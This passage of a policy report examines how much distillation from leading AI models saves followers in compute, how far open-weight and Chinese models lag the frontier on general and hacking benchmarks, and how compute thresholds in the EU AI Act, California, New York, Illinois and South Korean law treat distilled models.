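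"Several-fold" seems a reasonable guess, but the evidence combines quantities that are hard to convert into one another. Olmo 3 saved tokens, while the mini models saved parameters, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the mini models trained. Epoch AI also writes that the models distilled from R1 learned from its full probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on generated text. Hosted models return text, so the example is more relevant to followers than Epoch AI suggests.

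### Scaling laws for distillation

Better-controlled evidence comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple and the University of Oxford. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Each student learned to match its teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining, instead of predicting ordinary text. Their starting point is the scaling law for ordinary training:

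L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L is the model's loss (its prediction error), and E is the part that no model can remove. The remaining letters, except N and D, are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Adding parameters or data shrinks the second term, with diminishing returns.

For a student with N parameters that learns from D tokens, the law becomes

L_student = L_teacher + G × (A / N^α′ + B / D^β′)^γ′

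The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a shortfall, which shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more tokens. The factor G depends on how strong the teacher is compared with the student:

G = L_teacher^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_teacher / (d₁ × L_alone))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

Here L_alone is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are also fitted constants. The law predicts students' losses to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss.

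A better teacher lowers the first term of the student's loss but raises G, because its probabilities are harder to reproduce. The student improves overall at first, but past a certain point a better teacher makes it worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. A larger student, or one that trains for longer, can make use of a stronger teacher. Access to the leader's newest model therefore helps a follower less if the follower lacks the compute to train a student of suitable size.

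Busbridge and colleagues also work out when distillation is worth the compute. In simplified form, the total cost is

6 × N_student × D_student + 2 × N_teacher × D_student + 6 × N_teacher × D_teacher

The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher on the student's data, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. If a developer has to do all three to make one student, ordinary training always gives a better model for the same compute. If the teacher already exists, distillation is more efficient up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does just as well.

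A follower that queries a rival's hosted model is in the most favourable position, because the rival has both trained the teacher and runs it. The follower pays for the answers but uses its own chips only for the student. CNAS makes the same point about Chinese developers, whose scarce chips are then free for other work. The laws don't show how much such a follower saves, though, because they describe students that see the teacher's full probabilities and are judged by loss on web text, whereas a follower usually gets only text and cares about skills such as coding.

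In a controlled study, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (May 2026), Lu and Liu trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 different teachers. The best teachers improved the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 4.3% and its predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text by 8.9%, both relative to ordinary training. Judging by the scores reported for undistilled models of the same size, ordinary training would have needed about 70 to 90 billion tokens to match the student's best results. As a rough estimate, ordinary training would therefore take 1.4 to 1.8 times as much compute as distillation, not counting the teacher's compute.

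Lu and Liu also found the capacity gap. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, while one nearly five times larger raised it by only 2.8%. Even a teacher identical to the student except for its random starting point improved accuracy by 1.5%. In pretraining, at least, a follower can therefore get part of the benefit of distillation without access to the leader's model.

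### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Savings in pretraining may matter less than the training that follows, since reinforcement learning contributes a growing share of a model's performance. It is disputed whether distillation is becoming less important as a result.

Lambert, who expects distillation to matter less, thinks a teacher's answers help most when a developer enters a field where it has little data of its own. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. He also argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came out too late to have been a teacher for two leading Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

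Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, wrote in a June 2026 blog post that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much. He argues that distilled answers help a model start solving a type of problem, but the large gains come later, when it learns from its own attempts. A developer without a teacher model can have its own model attempt each problem many times and train it on the correct solutions, which wastes some compute but works. The developer can also pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies already do on a large scale. According to Millidge, the harder problems are building varied training environments and checking answers reliably, and a teacher's answers solve neither.

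CNAS argues that an early advantage from distillation grows at every later stage. In its account, a model that has learned from good examples can solve more of the problems it is given in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder ones. The improved model can then write better pretraining data for its successor, which starts out more capable.

The first step of CNAS's argument follows from how reinforcement learning works. DeepSeek's method has the model answer each question 16 times and raises the probability of the answers that score above the group's average. If all 16 answers are wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will get at least one right answer in only 1.6% of groups. If imitation raises its chance to 5%, the figure rises to 56%. Millidge accepts that reinforcement learning needs some initial success, but thinks a lack of it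 rarely holds developers back.

A follower can do without a teacher model if it has a strong base model, which takes a great deal of compute to pretrain unless someone else has published one. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a large sibling of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as R1's. This worked because the base model could already solve some problems. When DeepSeek tried the same approach early on with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, it got no meaningful improvement on AIME. A later attempt with a different 7-billion-parameter model reached 22.3%. A model of that size distilled from R1 reached 55.5%, though it started from a newer base model.

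The evidence from small models is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's accuracy (how often it is right on one attempt) from its capability (whether it can solve a problem at all in 256 attempts). In experiments with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised accuracy but did not widen the range of problems the models could solve. After this training, the smaller model could no longer solve a sixth of the test problems that it had previously solved only one to four times in 256 attempts. Distillation widened the range only when the teacher's answers contained knowledge the student lacked. Training the student only on answers to problems it could already sometimes solve raised its accuracy but did not widen its range.

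Another of their experiments complicates the claim that the real gains come from reinforcement learning. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which raised its test accuracy from 62.6% to 74.8%. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on at most 60,000 of the trained model's correct answers, and it reached 74.2%. Training the original model on its own correct answers barely helped. So one developer can obtain by imitation the gains that another produced by reinforcement learning, at least in a single subject and when both start from the same base model. If this holds more widely, followers will have more to copy as the role of reinforcement learning grows, though they will also have more work of their own to do.

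Distillation is not always the better method at this scale. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two methods on a range of small models, and only one model improved more with distillation. Each student was trained on just one teacher answer per question, much less data than the 800,000 examples that R1's students received.

Developers can also combine distillation with reinforcement learning. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), the teacher evaluates the student's own attempts during training. Running the teacher adds compute to each step, but the student quickly picked up the teacher's concise reasoning and wrote shorter answers, which could more than offset the added compute. However, of two teachers that both averaged about 59% on a set of benchmarks, the one trained to reason more briefly produced a weaker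 student. Like on-policy distillation, the procedure needs the teacher's probabilities, which a hosted model does not normally provide.

None of these experiments measures how much distillation has contributed to a leading Chinese model. CNAS acknowledges that a direct test would mean training such a model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It instead infers the benefit from the companies' behaviour, arguing that campaigns on this scale would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they were not worthwhile. But distillation is cheap enough that a company would be sensible to collect millions of answers even if they saved it only a few months of work, so its willingness to collect them is weak evidence that it needs them. The compounding that CNAS describes probably happens, but nobody has shown that it is large. Lambert and Millidge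 have the better argument about developers with strong base models and their own training environments, but their argument is weaker for smaller developers and for any field where a model cannot yet solve enough problems to begin learning from its own attempts.

### Narrow and broad capability

Adding distilled data does not make up for a student that is too small. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports that a student with 1.7 billion parameters stayed below its teacher's level on a reasoning task despite more examples, a different mixture of examples and longer training. A student with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher. Larger base models take more compute to pretrain, which is one reason to expect distillation to save little training compute for broad capability, where a model has to hold a great deal of knowledge as well as reason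 well.

The White House drew a similar distinction in its April 2026 memorandum on distillation, saying that models built this way do not match the original's full performance but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true until a few months earlier but no longer always is, and gives the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. Strength in one field does not show that a model is strong in general, but a model that matches the original in only some skills is still a concern if one of them is breaking into computer systems.

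Test scores alone cannot show where such a skill came from. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in software engineering and science than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, because technical skills may be easier to extract. Another possible explanation is that Chinese developers chose to spend limited compute on the most profitable skills.

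The distinction affects how much Epoch AI's estimate should reassure a regulator. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier through large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls, and that limited compute is what holds them back. A several-fold saving is consistent with both claims, since it would narrow a ten-fold gap in compute without closing it. But that estimate is for matching a leading model across its full range of skills. A developer that wants only one dangerous skill, and can download a good base model, may need an amount of compute much closer to the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP that DeepSeek used for its student.

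## How far following developers trail the leaders

The compute that distillation saves matters to regulators mainly because it affects how soon followers catch up. Researchers measure the capability lag, which is the time between a leader first reaching a level of performance and a follower matching it. Estimates for 2026 range from two to ten months, although most of them concern the same few Chinese models.

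### Calculating a lag

Researchers usually take a follower's model, find the earliest leading model that did at least as well on the same test, and subtract one release date from the other:

lag = release date of the follower's model − release date of the first leading model with an equal or higher score

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, measured the lag in hacking skills in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with hosted ones on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest tasks need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, succeeded about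 as often at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which gives a lag of four months.

GLM-5.2 was further behind on longer attacks. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must plan and carry out a whole intrusion by itself. One imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore gives the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks, though the ranges are closer to what a real attacker does.

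These figures are for the best follower. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on the corporate network test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking skill even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore trailed the frontier by more than seven months on that test.

A small error in a score can also produce a large error in a lag, because leading developers improve their public models in steps. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scores 149.9 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6. Both were released in April, within two weeks of each other. GLM-5.1 was level with GPT-5, so its lag was eight months. Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, so its lag was about five months. A difference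 of 1.7 points, well within the uncertainty of either score, shortened the lag by about three months.

### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have made similar calculations with different tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own evaluations of GLM-5.2. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale.

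| Measured by | Followers | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | General index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, to October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
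| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General; hacking | 6 months; 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General index | 3 months |

Epoch AI's figures for Chinese and open-weight models differ partly because they cover different models and years. The Chinese average goes back to 2023 and includes a gap of 14 months. The open-weight group includes American models, some of which were close to the frontier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, by Raschka's measure.

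Epoch AI's estimate of an average four-month lag in 2026 looks low. Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A simple calculation from the same scores gave a lag of eight months for GLM-5.1 and five months for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI presumably counts near-ties as matches, or averages in some other way that shortens the result.

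The lag also varies by subject, but testers disagree about how. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That makes hacking one of GLM-5.2's stronger subjects, but by Epoch AI's figures, open-weight models are weaker at hacking than they are on average. On Epoch AI's test using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and Epoch AI puts open-weight models about seven months behind.

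The measured gap seems to depend more on whether developers can see the test questions. On a set of 17 benchmarks in 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the leaders by 4 to 6 months where the questions were public and by 8 to 10 months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and can adjust their methods until scores rise. Private tests can be biased too. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores, and some leading developers have had access to supposedly private questions. The true gap may therefore be shorter than 8 to 10 months, but that figure is still probably the better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work, which is what a regulator needs to know.

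Old benchmarks can hide a lead altogether, because once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, followers can match their scores while remaining behind at everything else. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that models from every period shouldn't be compared on one fixed set of benchmarks. They also point out that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic so much money. In Raschka's figures, R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, a much smaller change than customers saw.

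The lag also depends on which dates are compared. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Moonshot offered a model that matched it, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its own service on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and published the weights on 4 November. The lag was therefore 52 days to the model's first availability to customers and 64 days to its release for download. Raschka's three months is the 93 days between Fable 5.1's release and 3 December, a figure that grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out.

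As a result, the gap repeatedly narrows and widens. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap grew because the leaders released new models while Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed the same.

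Measuring from different dates may also explain some of the disagreement about hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that the best open-weight model available in October matched the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. Zhipu had announced that model, GLM-5.3, in mid-August. If they counted back from October, the lag at release was only four or five months, which is in the lower part of AISI's range.

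These estimates all measure gaps that followers have already closed. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points, and the best open-weight model had 337. Nobody yet knows how long followers will take to reach 368.

### Models that leaders have not released

The estimates also count from a leading model's public release, although its developer had the capability earlier. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. OpenAI's o3 shows roughly how much this could change the estimates. Epoch AI's data list its publication date as 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and the release date of the customer version as 16 April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored slightly below o3 on Epoch AI's index. Its lag is seven and a half months from o3's release, or more than eleven months from the announcement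 if the announced version was as good as the released one.

Outsiders can rarely make this correction, because leaders keep their internal progress secret. In 2026 Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material "could accelerate other AI developers".

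The lag between leaders' and followers' best internal models is probably some weeks or months longer than the lag between their public releases. Followers also hold models back, which could in principle make the internal lag shorter, but leaders have had more reason to wait because they do more safety testing and have more to lose from being copied.

### What a steady lag means when the frontier moves fast

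A lag in months does not show how much better the leader's model is. That depends on how fast the frontier is moving. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If followers move along the same curve a fixed time later, then

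leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon = 2^(lag ÷ 3.6)

with the lag in months. A lag of 4 months gives 2^1.11, or about 2.2, and a lag of 7 months gives 2^1.94, or about 3.8. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so a follower 4 to 7 months behind would manage tasks of about 7 to 12 hours. This is only an illustration, because a follower that matches an older model on hacking or on a general index may not match its time horizon.

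If the doubling time were twice as long, the same lags would give factors of only 1.5 and 2. The lag can therefore shorten while the capability gap widens, if progress speeds up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. At the slower pace, AISI's 2025 figure of a 6 to 10 month lag represented as much progress as 3 to 5 months would now. The current lag of 4 to 7 months may therefore be a larger capability gap than the 2025 lag was. However, METR's estimate covers AI progress in general, and hacking skills may have improved at a different rate.

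Even if the gap is wider, followers' absolute capabilities still rise at the same pace as the frontier. A model well behind the frontier can still do serious damage. Browser makers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update, and Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

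### How much warning regulators get

Two effects described by Pilz and colleagues explain why followers should lag the leaders. Followers gain access to old capabilities as these get cheaper (the access effect), but the biggest spender reaches each new level of performance first (the performance effect). The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

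A simplified version of their model gives the length of the lag. Suppose that performance depends only on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithm. The leader has k times as much compute as the follower, efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, and the follower's compute grows by a factor of h each year. The follower matches the leader's present level when its own growth has made up the factor k, so

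lag in years = ln k ÷ ln(g × h)

If leaders have ten times as much compute as followers, and each year efficiency triples and compute grows five-fold, followers trail by ln 10 ÷ ln 15 years, or about ten months. A hundred-fold advantage in compute would only double the lag, to about twenty months. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders can also extend their lead by keeping their algorithms secret.

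Late discovery of a capability also shortens the useful part of the lag. A government can prepare only once somebody has noticed the capability, and Pilz and colleagues warn that developers without rigorous testing may not find every dangerous capability in a new model before the public does. If it takes three months to discover what a model can do, a lag of five months leaves two months to prepare. Testing before release lengthens the useful part of the lag by adding the time before the model becomes public.

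In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI described the lag as preparation time for defenders but would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, released in June, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. Defenders therefore had about five months after Mythos 5's release before anyone could download a model that performed similarly on these tests and remove its safeguards.

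Five months is enough time to find and fix many software flaws, especially with the help of the leading models, but probably not to replace old equipment that can't be updated. Five months may help defenders very little in biology. Pilz and colleagues expect some capabilities to heavily favour the attacker, because even a very good protein prediction model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. They therefore advise governments to act early against such capabilities.

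### How much of the narrow gap is due to distillation

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters, in an investigation carried by AsiaOne, that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters did not name any of the three, and none of them gave figures.

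The length of the lag doesn't settle the argument, because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. The table applies the simplified formula to both ends of the range Barnett collected for that rate, threefold and sixtyfold a year. It again assumes a tenfold difference in compute and fivefold yearly growth. If distillation reduced the compute a follower needs by a factor of five, which is plausible but somewhat generous, the follower's disadvantage would shrink from tenfold to twofold.

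| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag without distillation | Lag with a five-fold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10 months | 3 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 1.5 months |

If algorithms improve slowly, a lag of 4 to 7 months is hard to explain without distillation or some other shortcut, but if they improve very fast, followers could get that close without using the leaders' models. Followers probably cannot achieve the shortest figure in the table in practice, because they cannot collect answers from a leader's model until it is available, and must then train on them, test the result and release it.

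CNAS acknowledges that the patterns in the benchmark scores fit a developer's choice of priorities as well as they fit distillation, so the scores can't show which is responsible. To find out, analysts would need the developer's base model, its own training data and the distilled data, which is scattered across several American companies' servers, and they have none of these. Any answer could also go out of date, because developers keep finding new uses for a teacher model. CNAS expects using an American model as a grader to have quite different effects on problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve than on problems that take 10 million.

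CNAS still believes the effect is large, and offers some indirect evidence. It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also notes that selling expert-written training data and practice environments is a large industry in the United States, but that few companies do this in China. CNAS suggests that Chinese developers get this material from American models instead. Both points make dependence on distillation more plausible, but "shortcuts" could mean several things, and Chinese developers may be making more of their own data than outsiders can see.

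The developers' own explanations don't show how much distillation contributed either. Zhipu says GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including imitation of a teacher's answers and reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Anthropic recorded millions of exchanges with Zhipu in June and July, shortly before GLM-5.3 came out in August, so distillation could have contributed. But Zhipu's statement fits equally well with a model that improved mostly through reinforcement learning. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to original changes in its architecture and denies that it copied existing models. The new architecture could well have made K3 more efficient, but a developer can improve its architecture and distil at the same time.

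Chinese developers released no major flagship model for more than two months after Kimi K3. The gap came after Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports that many people took the gap as proof that earlier progress had depended on distillation, and argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro then proved them wrong. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro did have a shorter lag than Kimi K3, 64 days against 95.

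That counts against the American official's claim, but only modestly. Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on answers that, according to Anthropic, it had collected between May and July. Defences can also fail without anyone noticing. If distillation is the main reason for the narrow gap, and the defences work, the lag should grow over the next few releases as the stored answers become outdated. One model released three months after the last reported campaign is too little evidence to tell whether that will happen.

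## Training-compute thresholds in law

Most laws that single out advanced AI models do so by training compute. A model that learns from leading models and approaches their capabilities with less compute may therefore be exempt from duties that apply to them. Whether it is exempt depends on what each law counts as training compute and whether the law can also cover models below its threshold.

### The European Union's presumption

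The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can fine providers that neglect their duties, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the Act but do not bind the courts.

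The Act applies wherever the developer is based. A Chinese company that offers its model to European customers, or uploads the weights for them to download, is the model's provider. If the company clearly excludes the EU from distribution, a business that builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider instead. The duties are light for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, especially if the models are free and open-source. Providers of these open-source models need not keep technical documentation for regulators, but they must publish a summary of the training content.

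DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate, and its largest Qwen-based student about 3.5 × 10²⁴. Both are below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption covers neither. Distillation made no difference to coverage here, because R1 was itself efficient enough to stay below the threshold. By the 6ND formula, a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as R1 does, could train on 45 trillion tokens before passing 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as many as DeepSeek used for R1's base model.

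The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. This power is the EU's best answer to distillation because it applies regardless of how the model acquired those capabilities.

However, the European Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed level, and it expects the level to change as models improve. A follower that matches the leaders of five months ago may not match today's most advanced models, though it may be just as useful to a hacker as those older models were. A definition based on the most advanced models is therefore awkward for regulating followers, although the Commission could still rely on a follower's impact.

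### Counting the teacher's compute

The AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data in training compute. Under the guidelines, a developer that trains on non-public synthetic data must count the operations used to generate that data, including those used for answers the developer discarded. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best 10, the operations for all 100 count. The guidelines don't limit the count to operations on the developer's own chips, so a follower that collected answers from a rival's hosted model would apparently have to count the rival's operations too. The follower would have to guess the number, because it would rarely know the size of the rival's model.

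The rule changes little, because generating text is cheap compared with training. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to generate a token. Suppose a follower collects 400 billion tokens, which was Lambert's upper estimate for the first Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns, from a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters per token:

2 × (10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹¹) = 8 × 10²² FLOP

This is 0.8% of the EU's threshold. If the follower had kept only a tenth of what the teacher wrote, counting all of it would bring the share to 8%. Alibaba's 151 million reported exchanges with Claude would come to 3% to 8%, assuming the same teacher size and Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The guidelines allow a provider's estimate of its total to be off by 30%, so these amounts would matter only for a model already close to the threshold.

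Training the teacher takes far more compute, but the guidelines let a developer exclude compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation", even if it trained the parent itself. Counting this compute would put almost every student model over the threshold. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so any model trained on its answers would start at 50 times the EU's threshold. Meituan's small model for organising teams of AI agents would be assigned all the compute used to train GPT-4o, which wrote the plans it was trained on. Developers who had never queried a teacher would also be affected, because the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text. The Commission exempts the compute used to generate public synthetic data partly because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public data.

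Counting only part of the teacher's compute would avoid this, but there is no obvious way to set the share. If the share were based on training tokens, almost none of R1's compute would count toward its student. The student's 4.3 billion tokens from R1 were about 0.02% of the 18 trillion in its base model's pretraining, even though it learned much of its reasoning from them. A share based on how much the student had improved would make more sense, but a regulator would have to test the student to calculate it, and the test results would then be more useful than the compute figure.

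### Modified models

The guidelines count the compute behind any weights that a developer reuses, so the total for R1's student includes the full 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of its Qwen base model. But under a separate rule, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes its provider, and so responsible for it, only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, so the cutoff for a model with systemic risk is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

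DeepSeek spent about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP on fine-tuning its student. It would have needed almost 600 times as much to reach a third of the base model's compute, so under this rule it would not count as the provider of its distilled model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify models become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The Commission reasonably expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to change a model significantly, but distillation can do so with a thousandth of the original compute. The one-third figure is only an indication. The Commission could still hold a distiller responsible, because the underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. It also says its approach may change as technology and the market evolve.

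When a leading developer distils its own model, however, its duties for the original may also cover the smaller version. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as a single model, with duties that last throughout its lifecycle. They mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It is unclear whether the duties would still cover the smaller version if it was pretrained separately.

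### American states and South Korea

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI legislation). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data or teacher models. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

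If distillation cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of five, a student trained just below 10²⁶ FLOP could match an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as Grok 4 took. Even a twofold saving would let an uncovered follower match some models that the law covers. California has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate such a model.

California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged in the law that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to keep them aimed at the frontier. This would tend to raise the threshold as leading developers use more compute.

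New York tried to cover distillation directly. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. A model distilled from one of these also counted as a frontier model if its own training compute cost more than $5 million.

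The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* removes the distillation clause. It repeals the earlier article, replaces it with definitions almost identical to California's, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

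Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, including through an API, are not frontier developers. A follower that trains a new model on answers from an API is doing more than that, but the amended law covers it only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

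Illinois also adopted the 10²⁶ threshold, in a law that takes effect on the same day as New York's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The audits should produce better information about the leading developers, but they do not extend the law to any more of the developers that follow them.

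South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026, is even harder for a follower to trigger. Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that its safety rules for the most capable models apply only if a model reaches the 10²⁶ compute threshold, represents state-of-the-art technology and could have widespread, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. A distilled model could fall short of the compute threshold and the state of the art and still be dangerous. The Korean rules on modification suit distillation better than the EU's, because a company can become responsible for a model by fine-tuning it in a way that changes its risk profile, however little compute it uses. But this applies only if the original model already meets all three conditions.

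The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated July 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds tests of revenue and spending.

| Law | Status | Threshold (operations) | Tests of the developer's size | Distilled model below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ | None | Covered if the Commission designates it |
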